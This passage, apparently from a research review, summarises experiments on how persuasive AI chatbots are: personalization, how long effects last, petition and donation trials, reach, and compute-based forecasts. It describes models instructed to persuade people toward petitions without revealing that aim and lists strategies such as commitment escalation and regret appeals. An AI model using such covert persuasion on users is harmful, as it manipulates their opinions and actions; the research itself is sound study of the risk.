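- They added the person's opinion score, and the person's own written reasons for it, to the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and nine further details, such as age, party and ideology.
- They trained a reward model to use all of this information when choosing among candidate replies.

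Personalization added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) on average across all methods and experiments, and no personalization method added more than one point in any experiment. The average condition moved people 9.4 points, so the gain was about 5%. The information prompt added more than five times as much. The line fitted through all 17 models implies that doubling a model's compute would add about as much as personalization did.

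### New trials in 2026

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested personalization on real donations. Participants read six short social media fundraising posts for cancer charities and could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 or a human wrote each post for people of the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, for a different kind of person, or for no one in particular.

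In the first study, with 658 people, tailored posts did no better than general ones in donations or ratings. GPT-4.5's wrongly tailored posts got clearly lower ratings. The second study, with 642 people, had more complicated results.

| Second study | Tailored to the reader | General | Tailored to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given per post (all writers) | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
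| Persuasiveness rating, GPT-4.5's posts (1–7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |

People again rated GPT-4.5's tailored and general posts similarly, but this time they donated significantly more in response to tailored posts, about a quarter of a cent more per post. The donation figures combine human and AI posts. The researchers reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first study but recruited new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves, so better human tailoring might explain the new gain. The gain did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, but the test could easily have missed a difference.

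In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model remembered the earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long survey, and a third had no information about the person. The study was about how people respond to personalized advice, so the model was not meant to change anyone's opinion.

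People noticed the personalization but did not feel closer to the personalized models. After the first day, they reported being less willing to take those models' advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. But on the first day the memory version had no memories to draw on, only instructions on how to personalize, which may have caused the gap. The gap later narrowed, especially for the version with the survey profile.

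In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset and argued with GPT-4 Turbo, which received their heart rate and pupil size in half of the conversations. In these conversations, opinions moved an extra 0.57 points toward the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale, or about 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale, with an interval from 1 to 18. This would be a remarkably large effect, but the study was very small. The researchers also told the model to infer the person's mood and adapt its tone in these conversations but not in the others. The model asked fewer questions when it had the data, so it may have been more persuasive because it argued more directly.

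### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the trials. The last column shows the effect of adding personal data, which is not always the main result in a study's abstract.

| Study | Participants | What the model knew | Comparison | Outcome | Effect of personalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Six demographic details | Same model without them | Agreement after a debate | Odds +48.7%, not significant |
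| Matz and colleagues | 1,788 | Psychological profile | Non-personalized messages | Ratings, willingness to pay or donate | Significant gain |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | Up to nine details | Best general message | Opinion | −1.4 pp, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | 3,681 | Demographics and politics | General message | Change in opinion | No clear difference |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977, some more than once | Opinion, reasons and up to nine details | Same approach without the data | Opinion after a conversation | +0.43 pp |
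| Caffier and colleagues | 1,300 | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | General posts | Donations and ratings | More donations in one of two studies |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Survey profile or past conversations | Same model without memory | Closeness, willingness to take advice | Mostly none, at first negative |
| Wei and colleagues | 24 | Heart rate and pupil size | Model without data or instructions to use it | Ratings and opinion | Large gain |

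Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers compare personalized AI with. A personalized model can persuade better than a human because it writes well, whether or not the personal data helped. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI advertisements matched to personality with human experts' advertisements and found no significant difference. That result shows AI can tailor advertisements about as well as experts, but not whether tailoring makes them more persuasive.

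A message written for the wrong person is also a poor benchmark, because a campaign with no data about its audience would send a general message instead. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, the general message did best. Correctly tailored messages beat wrongly tailored ones by 1.7 points on average, although not significantly, so a researcher who ran only that comparison might conclude that tailoring helps.

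The measured effect of personalization also depends on the outcome. Readers in the same experiment were slightly more likely to think that an accurately tailored message would convince people like themselves, but it didn't persuade them any better. In the donation study, by contrast, ratings were equal but donations differed. Ratings of how convincing a message seems are therefore poor evidence of how much it changes what people think or do.

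Models may also make little use of personal data. Argyle and colleagues had a language model summarize the main argument of each text, and found that tailored and general messages differed in presentation but had largely the same main arguments. Salvi and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4's style hardly changed when it had personal data. Personality may be more useful than demographics for choosing a tone, which could help explain the better results for advertisements, but no trial here compared the two directly.

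A conversation soon reveals a lot about a person, even to a model given no personal data. Someone who objects to a higher minimum wage because of the cost to small shops will probably say so by the second turn. The British experiments therefore measured the benefit of having this information in advance, which may be small because it comes out anyway. In the debates by Salvi and colleagues, people argued for an assigned side and may have revealed less about their own views, so six demographic details could have been more useful. This explanation doesn't work for static messages, where the model gets no information from the reader and tailoring still added little.

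The remaining disagreement may be due to chance. If final opinions scatter by 15 points around what people's first answers predict, as in the British experiments, a study needs about 19,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. All the other trials were far smaller, so they could detect only large effects, and significant gains in small studies are usually overestimates.

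### Larger gains for some people

A small average gain can hide large gains for some people. An average of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moves 0.43 points further, that one person in twenty moves 8.6 points further and nobody else is affected, or that half of the people move 2.86 points further and the other half 2 points less. The last possibility fits the concern about stereotypes, since a message written for a typical member of a group may persuade typical members and annoy the rest.

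An experiment can't easily distinguish these cases, because no one sees both the personalized version and the other one. The spread of opinions barely helps, since in the second case it would grow only from 15.0 to about 15.1 points.

Researchers have found little evidence so far that some groups respond more strongly to personalized messages. Hackenburg and Margetts checked six characteristics and found a significant difference only for age: microtargeted messages had more effect on people aged 46 or older. With six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 26% chance of at least one false positive, so this result needs replication. Argyle and colleagues split their participants by initial opinion and found no significant differences between general and tailored messages within any group, but most of those groups had fewer than 170 people per condition, too few to rule out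 a moderate gain from tailoring.

Personal data can also be useful without tailoring the argument. In the British experiments, people who initially disagreed with the model's position moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. A campaign could use data to find such people and give them all the same argument. It could also choose which issue to raise with each voter. The political experiments assigned the issue in advance, so their results don't measure what a campaign would gain from choosing it.

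### What nobody has tested

In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree with their critics that their null result is not conclusive. They tested one model with one prompting method and expect later experiments to find some advantage from personalization. Most of the evidence is limited in the same way, because nearly all the persuasion trials used GPT-4 or other models from 2025 or earlier. Argyle and colleagues add that hard-to-get background information, or repeated contact with the same persuader, might matter more than the demographic details they used.

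Someone who has used an assistant with long-term memory for a year may have told it about their health, money, family and doubts, and may have learned to trust its advice. No persuasion trial has tested a model under similar conditions. In the levers study, the model had at most a few reasons the participant had written and nine personal details, and it had no history with them.

The closest evidence comes from the five-day trial at Google DeepMind, and it is tentative and mixed. Personal disclosures in people's messages rose faster when the model remembered earlier conversations. In an exploratory analysis, people who had used this version also accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions in a final task (0.17 standard deviations). However, they were less likely than the control group to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable. These differences are small, and regular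 users have far more than five conversations with an assistant in a year.

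## Do the measured gains last, and do they change what people do?

Researchers fitted the scaling curves to opinions that people reported within minutes of reading a message or finishing a conversation. The curves can be used to predict political influence only if the models that shift these opinions most also shift opinions most weeks later, or get more people to act. Follow-up surveys show that most of the effect fades within months, though some lasts. No follow-up has tested whether the gain from scale fades at the same rate. Experiments with petitions suggest that a shift in opinion poorly predicts what people do.

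### What is left after a month or more

In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from experiment 1 again a month later. Among people who had talked with GPT-4o, 36% of the immediate effect from the first round of conversations remained, and 42% from the second. The election experiments by Lin and colleagues gave a similar result. Roughly one-third of the effect lasted a month, according to Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

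*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla et al., 2025) found that the effects faded more slowly. In December 2024, 5,198 Americans talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about in-state tuition for illegal immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for it, or watched an unrelated video. Five weeks later, 3,412 of them answered the same questions again. The conversation kept 57% of its effect on an index of three immigration questions, and the video kept 56%.

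The longest follow-up comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from its three opinion experiments rated the same issues again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The table shows the American results converted to a 0–100 scale.

| Study | Persuader | Time since conversation | Effect at first | Effect left | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
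| Hackenburg and colleagues, levers study | GPT-4o | 1 month | about 8.5 pp | 3.2 pp | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 weeks | 9.1 pp | 5.2 pp | 57% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Several AI models | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% |

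The AI's remaining effect was small but probably real, with an interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but people were as likely to return after talking with an AI as with a human, and the AI's lead held up after the researchers adjusted for people who didn't return.

The share of the effect that remains also depends on the question. In the American follow-up, the conversation and the video each initially raised the share of people supporting in-state tuition by about 13 percentage points, but a month later the increase was about 5 points. That is a loss of roughly 60%, compared with 43% on the three-question index.

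The effect does not seem to shrink at a constant rate. If it fell to 40% of its previous size each month, only about 1%, or 0.1 of the original 12.9 points, would be left after five months. The measured effect was 1.9 points, so much of the shift seems to disappear within weeks while a small part lasts much longer. This pattern is only a rough guide because the comparison runs across studies with different models and issues.

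The effects of a conversation with AI can fade within a week. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted for five minutes with a bot that discussed either how Republicans think about environmental policy or cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans made participants 9.75 points warmer toward them, but most of that gain was gone a week later. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the effects of a single conversation also did not last. Feelings about the other party are a different outcome from opinions on policy, and things people hear every day may push those feelings back.

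How much the fading matters depends on how soon people have to decide. A campaign loses little of its effect if it reaches voters the evening before an election, but most of it if it reaches them in spring for an autumn election.

### Does the gain from scale fade too?

If every model's effect fades by the same proportion, the gain from scale shrinks by that proportion too, and the ranking of models stays the same. Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points among chat-tuned models, and that gain would shrink to about 0.7 points after a month and about 0.3 points after 5 to 10 months.

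The levers study can't confirm this because its analysis of lasting effects covered only people who had talked with GPT-4o, although experiment 1 also included the ten chat-tuned models. The closest evidence comes from other comparisons between a stronger and a weaker persuader, and their results are mixed.

| Comparison | Lead at first | Lead at follow-up | Share of the lead left |
|---|---|---|---|
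| GPT-4o in conversation, over its static messages | 2.9 pp | 0.2 pp | 7% |
| AI, over human persuaders | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp | 27% |

The static messages kept about half of their effect, a larger share than the conversations kept, and the AI kept a larger share of its lead over humans than of its effect as a whole. Both results are still compatible with all the effects fading by the same proportion. In that case, GPT-4o's conversations would have kept a lead of about 1.1 points over the static messages. The original lead was uncertain by 1.5 points in either direction, so a follow-up with fewer people could easily show a lead of 0.2 points instead. The interval for the AI's remaining lead over humans is 0.5 to 2.4 points, or 9% to 43% of the original lead. That range includes 14%, the share of its whole effect that the AI kept.

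Proportional fading is therefore a reasonable assumption, but it could be wrong in either direction. A larger model might persuade mainly with extra facts that people soon forget, so its advantage would fade faster than the rest of the effect. Or it might make an argument that people keep thinking about, and its advantage would last longer.

### An experiment with real petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether a conversation with a model makes people sign a real petition. They recruited 14,779 British adults through Prolific for two experiments. Some took part in both, giving 17,950 responses.

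Each participant got one of eight petitions, run by organizations such as the Woodland Trust and the Electoral Reform Society. Six of the eight appeared in both experiments. The procedure had four steps:

1. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organization behind it on seven-point scales.
2. They exchanged between two and ten turns with a model that was under instructions to get them to sign, without revealing that aim. About a fifth of participants formed the control group and talked with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling.
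3. They rated the petition and the organization again.
4. They chose whether to sign. Anyone who wanted to went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organization and clicked a button. The team counted only people who finished all of this.

The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants and used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The models used facts about the issue, facts about the organization, or one of 200 randomly generated prompts. The second, in March 2026, had 9,950 participants and compared eight strategies using four models: GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

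| Outcome, compared with the control group | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Gave charity money to the organization rather than elsewhere | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 points | – |
| Clicks in a dull task that earned money for the organization (up to 100) | +2.3 | – |
| Support for the petition | +0.07 to +0.20 standard deviations, depending on the prompt | +0.15 standard deviations |

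These are large effects for a seven-minute conversation. Many of the other randomized experiments on petition signing that the team reviewed had smaller effects, including some with face-to-face canvassing. The clicking result is the weakest because it depended on a single petition about child poverty.

The increase from 12.8 to 19.7 points doesn't show that newer models are better at getting people to act. Both experiments used the prompt with facts about the issue, and its effect rose only from about 12 to 16 points. Much of the remaining increase came from the new strategies. The four models in the second experiment also had broadly similar effects, although GPT-4.1 came out about ten months before Claude Opus 4.6.

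The control group didn't discuss the petition, so comparing against it doesn't show how much of the gain came from persuasion and how much from having just spent seven minutes on the subject. A group that read a short description of the petition, or received a polite request to sign, would help separate the two.

### Signing did not follow opinion

Conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between the two effects across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

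These correlations are too imprecise to settle whether the two outcomes are related. With 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight, a correlation of 0.18 has an interval of about −0.6 to 0.8. Each combination in the first experiment also had only about 430 participants, so its estimated effect on signing could be off by about four percentage points either way, enough to hide a real relation.

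The randomized comparison of strategies is stronger evidence.

| Strategy | What the model did | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Mega | Chose freely among the other strategies | +23.7 points |
| Implementation intentions | Helped the person plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 points |
| Commitment escalation | Moved step by step from shared values to a pledge | +20.6 points |
| Emotion, identity, regret, or facts about impact | Stirred empathy and outrage, praised the person as someone who acts on their values, had them imagine regretting inaction, or showed what one person's action achieves | between 16.2 and 20.6 points each |
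| Facts about the issue | Gave evidence and expert findings on the cause | +16.2 points |

Presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. In the first experiment, the facts prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts, but produced about the same number of signatures. Conditions in which people said they had learned more also changed opinions more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments) but did not produce more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16).

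The number of claims a model makes is the leading explanation for why some models change opinions more than others. If larger models are more persuasive mainly because they supply more facts, that advantage may do little to make people act. The strategies also differed much less in their effects on signing, which ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points, than in their effects on support, where the best strategy had more than ten times the effect of the worst. Differences between models could likewise be smaller for actions than for opinions.

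But these experiments tested only capable models from large companies, whose ability to change opinions may vary too little to predict how many people sign. The smallest models on the conversation scaling curve barely moved opinions, and they would probably also struggle to help someone plan to sign a petition. A petition experiment with small and large chat-tuned models would show whether scale affects what people do. The 2026 experiments show only that, among strong models, being better at changing opinions doesn't guarantee more signatures.

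The team's exploratory analysis suggests why the two outcomes differ. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and raised signing mainly among people who did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilization. The British scaling experiments mostly measured persuasion, since people who began by disagreeing with the model moved furthest. A campaign that wants its supporters to turn out needs a model that can mobilize them, and no scaling curve measures that ability.

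The election experiments by Lin and colleagues show the same split. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump raised the stated likelihood of voting among that candidate's supporters, by 2.4 points for Harris and 2.6 points for Trump, but did not change it among the opponent's supporters. The gains came mostly from people who were not already certain to vote.

Facts mattered more in those experiments than in the petition study, at least for stated vote choice. In Canada, a model arguing for Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 9.8 points over the group that heard the case for his opponent, Mark Carney. Telling the model to avoid facts reduced this effect by 6.9 points. The same instruction made no significant difference when the model argued for Carney. A stated vote is a survey answer given right after the conversation,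 so it may behave more like an opinion than like a petition signature, which requires a name and an email address.

### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could raise more money than 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and the model each tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Conversations typically took ten minutes, and a control group of 341 people talked about a non-political topic.

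| Persuader | Participants | Extra share of the £1 bonus donated (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3 points (16.6 to 26.0) |
| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6) |

Claude raised 14.7 points more than the canvassers (11.3 to 18.1), or about 15 pence more per person. The share of people it persuaded to give something was 6.0 points higher, and those who gave also gave more. The canvassers had to type, which may have hidden skills they use when speaking.

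Claude had a prompt to use facts about what a donation achieves rather than about the cause in general. So the petition results mean that a model tuned to give a lot of evidence about an issue is not tuned to get people to act, not that information is useless for that purpose.

The experiment compares one model with humans, so it doesn't show whether a larger or newer model would raise more. The amounts are also small, and people were giving away money they had just received. About four and a half months later, the team surveyed the participants again and gave them a new £1 bonus. By then, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations, and the gap between them was 1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0).

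Unlike a change of opinion, an action can still have its effect after the persuasion fades. The first donation had already reached the charity, and a signature stays on a petition after the signer has lost interest. For a single action right after a conversation, the immediate effect is therefore the relevant measure. In the follow-up, people had not become more generous toward the charity in general, which a fundraiser would need for regular donations.

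### Who would talk to a persuasive chatbot?

All of these effects depend on the conversation taking place. A typical conversation lasted 7 to 14 minutes across the studies. Chen and colleagues, following the political scientist John Zaller, divide political persuasion into two steps, since a voter must receive a message before accepting it. Researchers in the scaling experiments paid participants to take part, so the experiments measure only acceptance.

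To test how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot, the team advertised conversations with one on Meta's platforms. Of the 8,253 people who saw one advertisement that offered $1 for taking part, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two.

The team then estimated the cost per persuaded voter. It assumed that 5% of the people who talk with the chatbot switch sides permanently, based on the effect that remained after five weeks.

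| Way of reaching voters | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage over video advertisements depends on assumptions that favor it. The team assumed that a video advertisement has only 1% of its survey effect in real life, the lowest estimate among 12 experts, while a chatbot keeps all of its effect. With the median expert's estimate of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. The team also found that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta.

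Reach is a bigger obstacle than cost. If 130 million American adults saw the paid advertisement, the same response rate would give about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, which would yield 5,500 persuaded voters.

These figures help show how large the gain from scale is in practice. Suppose a million adults see the advertisement and ten times more compute makes a model 15% more persuasive, as the levers study estimates for current frontier models.

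| Change | Conversations | Persuaded voters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,800 | 440 |
| Ten times the compute | 8,800 | 510 |
| Twice as many people respond to the advertisement | 17,700 | 880 |

A slightly better advertisement could have as much effect as a far more expensive model. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) makes the general argument that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a highly persuasive message is rarely even ten times more persuasive than an average one. The levers study, which Tappin also worked on, describes voluntary attention as a critical bottleneck.

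The people most worth persuading may be the least likely to take part. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* points out that committed partisans are unlikely to seek out such conversations. A more capable model might hold people's attention better and so increase its reach, but the scaling studies can't test this because they paid everyone to begin.

The bottleneck is much weaker for a company that already runs a popular assistant. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and nobody has to pay those people to start talking. Most of them want help with something else, so a political argument might take up only a few sentences. But they come back, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. A small lasting gain from scale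 could grow over a year of use if each conversation adds a little to what remains of the last, but not if each only restores what has faded.

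## What do these results imply for forecasting?

If only model scale changed, the persuasive effect of the largest models would grow by about one percentage point a year. Post-training can add several points in a single update, but outsiders can't predict when, because companies rarely explain what they changed. Forecasts based on compute alone therefore understate the uncertainty.

### From compute to points per year

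In the conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a line to all 17 models and extended it past the largest. On that line, a model with ten times the compute of the frontier models of spring 2025 would move people 1.59 points further than those models, and one with a hundred times the compute would move them 3.19 points further.

Turning this into a yearly rate requires an estimate of how fast compute grows. The study puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and Grok-3, released in February 2025, at 4.64 × 10²⁶. That is a 22-fold increase in 23 months, or about fivefold a year. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70, so the yearly gain is

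1.59 × 0.70 ≈ 1.1 points.

At this pace, a hundredfold increase would take just under three years. But this growth rate is based on only two models, and both compute figures are third-party estimates. The next table shows the yearly gain for three growth rates, at the central estimate of the slope and at both ends of its 95% interval.

| Growth in compute per year | Slope of 1.07 | Slope of 1.59 | Slope of 2.13 |
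|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.3 pp | 0.5 pp | 0.6 pp |
| Fivefold | 0.7 pp | 1.1 pp | 1.5 pp |
| Tenfold | 1.1 pp | 1.6 pp | 2.1 pp |

Forecasts of AI persuasiveness depend as much on how fast models scale as on how much persuasiveness rises with scale. Hackenburg and colleagues consider it unclear how long investment can sustain the pace of scaling.

These figures describe the average model of a given scale, and individual releases vary a lot around that average. The four models in experiment 3 scatter around the pooled slope with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. If a model used five times the compute of one released a year earlier, and each deviated from the line by that much at random, the newer model would be less persuasive about a third of the time.

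The pooled slope may also be the wrong one for forecasting, because companies will post-train every future frontier model in their own way. Among models post-trained this way, the slope was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in scale, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. If scale grows fivefold a year, persuasiveness would rise by about 0.2 points a year, though the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 1.3.

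### What is a post-training update worth in compute?

The same slope can express other gains as an equivalent increase in compute:

equivalent increase = 10^(gain / slope)

At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, matching the 3.50-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o would take 10^(3.50 / 1.59), or about 160 times the compute. The two versions came out seven months apart, while compute growing fivefold a year would take more than three years to increase 160-fold.

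The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the experiments, makes a similar comparison in *How do AI models persuade?* (2025). It writes that the gap exceeds what its statistical models predict even from a hundredfold increase in compute. That is true of the 3.50-point gap, which includes conversations with reward modelling. The gap between the two versions as OpenAI released them was 3.15 points, which corresponds to about a 96-fold increase in compute, just short of a hundredfold.

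The table converts several gains using each of the three published slopes.

| Change | Gain | Pooled slope (1.59) | Chat-tuned slope (1.83) | Developer slope (0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, including reward modelling | 3.50 pp | 160× | 82× | 87 billion× |
| GPT-4o update, as released | 3.15 pp | 96× | 53× | 7 billion× |
| Reward modelling, Llama models | 2.32 pp | 29× | 19× | 18 million× |
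| Information prompt | 2.29 pp | 28× | 18× | 14 million× |
| Reward modelling, companies' models | 0.63 pp | 2.5× | 2.2× | 93× |
| Personalization | 0.43 pp | 1.9× | 1.7× | 22× |

The figures in the last column are absurdly large, but there is a case for using them because GPT-4o is a developer post-trained model. The formula divides by the slope and then raises ten to the power of the result, so a small slope produces enormous numbers. If the slope were zero, no amount of compute could match the update, and the interval for the developer slope includes zero. At the top of that interval, matching the 3.50-point gap would take 78 times the compute. The data are therefore consistent with any compute multiplier of 78 or more.

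The pooled slope gives more sensible numbers, but they are still imprecise. Across its interval, the same gap corresponds to between 44 and nearly 1,900 times the compute. The conversion also assumes that the trend continues beyond the range of models tested. Training GPT-4o with 160 times its estimated compute would take 6.1 × 10²⁷ operations, 13 times as many as Grok-3.

Compute equivalents also make two different kinds of progress look interchangeable. A company with enough money can increase compute again next year, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the GPT-4o update was one of many possible improvements or a gain the company can't repeat.

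### Why pre-training compute may be a poor predictor

Effective compute counts only the operations used in pre-training. Companies now also improve their models with much longer post-training and by having them write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering. Neither changes effective compute, so a company could make a model far more capable without moving it along the horizontal axis of the scaling graph.

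The fitted data also end with Grok-3. Companies have since released several generations of models without publishing their training compute, so researchers can't place them on the curve without more guesswork. But models' general abilities have improved greatly. Chen and colleagues note that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 54% in June 2024 to 93% in December 2025. A curve based on pre-training compute can't show whether persuasiveness rose along with these abilities.

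It is hard to predict how much reasoning helps a model persuade, because none of the large experiments on scale varied reasoning time alone. A model that plans before it replies might choose better arguments, much as reward modelling selected from 12 candidate replies. But planning takes time, and AI's advantage over human persuaders seems to come partly from giving long answers instantly.

### The most persuasive combination tested

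Another way to look ahead is to combine everything that already works. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what a model designed for maximum persuasion would achieve, using conversations they had already collected:

1. They trained a random forest to predict the average opinion change in each condition from the experiment, model, post-training, prompt and personalization.
2. They used it to predict results for conversations that it had not seen in training.
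3. They picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured how far these had actually moved people compared with the control group.

The second step was needed because picking the 500 conversations with the largest opinion changes would mostly have selected people whose answers changed by chance. The predictions depended only on the conditions, so luck in an individual conversation could not affect which conversations were chosen.

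| Participants | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.4 pp | 15.9 pp | 69% |
| People who initially disagreed | 15.2 pp | 26.5 pp | 74% |

A 26.5-point shift is large enough to move someone from 30 on the scale (clearly opposed) to 56.5 (mildly in favor). But with only 500 conversations, chance could move the 15.9-point estimate by about 1.3 points in either direction.

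The methods seem to work at least as well together as separately. The newer GPT-4o with reward modelling moved people 12.74 points on average across all eight prompts. The information prompt was about 1.2 points better than the average condition, so adding the two gives roughly 14 points. The remaining 2 or so of the 15.9 points may come from an interaction, since the most persuasive models gained the most from the information prompt, but some of it could be chance.

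Frontier models moved people 10.6 points on average when the study took place. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, scale alone would need about 2,000 times more compute to reach 15.9 points, or nearly five years if compute grows fivefold a year. In spring 2025, a campaign could already have combined the methods that produced the 15.9-point effect. That effect is therefore a better guide than the scaling trend to what a determined persuader could do soon, at least with paid participants and immediately after a conversation.

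The estimate covers only the combinations that the team tested, so it is not an upper limit. The team's reward model, for instance, chose among replies that all followed the same prompt.

### Possible ceilings

The agreement scale limits how much persuasion can grow, because nobody can score above 100. The average person is far from that limit. If people start at 50 and a frontier model moves them to 60.6, moving them to 100 would take about 25 more tenfold increases in compute at the pooled slope. But the limit already matters for people who mostly agree. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and only 3.7 points at the 75th. The researchers suggest this may be partly because people who already agreed had less room to change.

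Frontier models already had perfect task completion scores in 2024, so larger models can't become more persuasive by scoring higher on task completion. Forecasts of how much more persuasive static messages could become depend on which curve the forecaster extends. Hackenburg and colleagues extended their best-fitting curve from the 300 billion parameters they assumed for the frontier models of 2024.

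| Curve | Gain at 3 trillion parameters | Gain at 30 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic (best fit) | under 1 pp | 1.25 pp |
| Power law | – | up to about 5 pp |
| Log-linear, slope from the main analysis | 2.9 pp | 5.8 pp |

The last row multiplies the published slope by the increase in scale. It exceeds the power law, even though a power law bends upward, because it comes from a different kind of fit than the other two rows. The curves fit the existing data almost equally well, yet their forecasts differ by a factor of four or more. The researchers point out that a difference between one and five points can decide an election.

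The same study estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for 200-word messages from models without persuasion post-training. AI conversations have since exceeded that estimate, averaging 13.9 points over the control group in the first two experiments against human persuaders. A ceiling for one format may therefore not apply to another, although the two studies also differ in country and issues.

People may also have a limit to how far they can be persuaded in one conversation, as some theories of communication predict. In the experiments against human persuaders, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human. A better argument might persuade the 52% whom the AI did not win over, or no conversation of this length might be enough.

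If information is what persuades, the most concrete limit is how much of it people can take in. In those experiments, persuasion rose by 2.6 points with each doubling of the number of claims. At that rate, two more doublings would add about 5 points but would require 148 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or one every six seconds. The researchers warn that many claims in quick succession could leave people unable to tell which ones matter. Beyond some point, a model could become more persuasive only by finding better claims, since people couldn't take in more of them.

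AI could have less influence even if each conversation stays as persuasive, because platforms may tighten identity checks and keep AI persuaders away from many users. People might also learn to dismiss arguments they recognize as AI-written, but the evidence for this is weak so far, because labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

### What people expected in 2024

Public expectations of AI persuasion in 2024 went well beyond the evidence. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that they considered large-scale manipulation of public opinion among the most worrying and plausible risks of future AI. According to Bocconi, experts were talking of "superhuman persuasion." The static-message experiment suggested otherwise, and its published version predicted that a new model, even one orders of magnitude larger, "may not offer significant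 persuasive advantage over existing models or human baselines."

| Expectation or open question in 2024 | Result in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|
| Larger models will write only slightly more persuasive short messages | GPT-4o's messages and GPT-4.5's both moved people by roughly 7 points, in separate experiments |
| Conversation may persuade more than a single message | It added 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5 |
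| Personalization may help more in conversation | It added 0.43 points |
| Training for persuasion may raise the ceiling | Reward modelling added 2.3 points to open models and 0.6 to companies' models |
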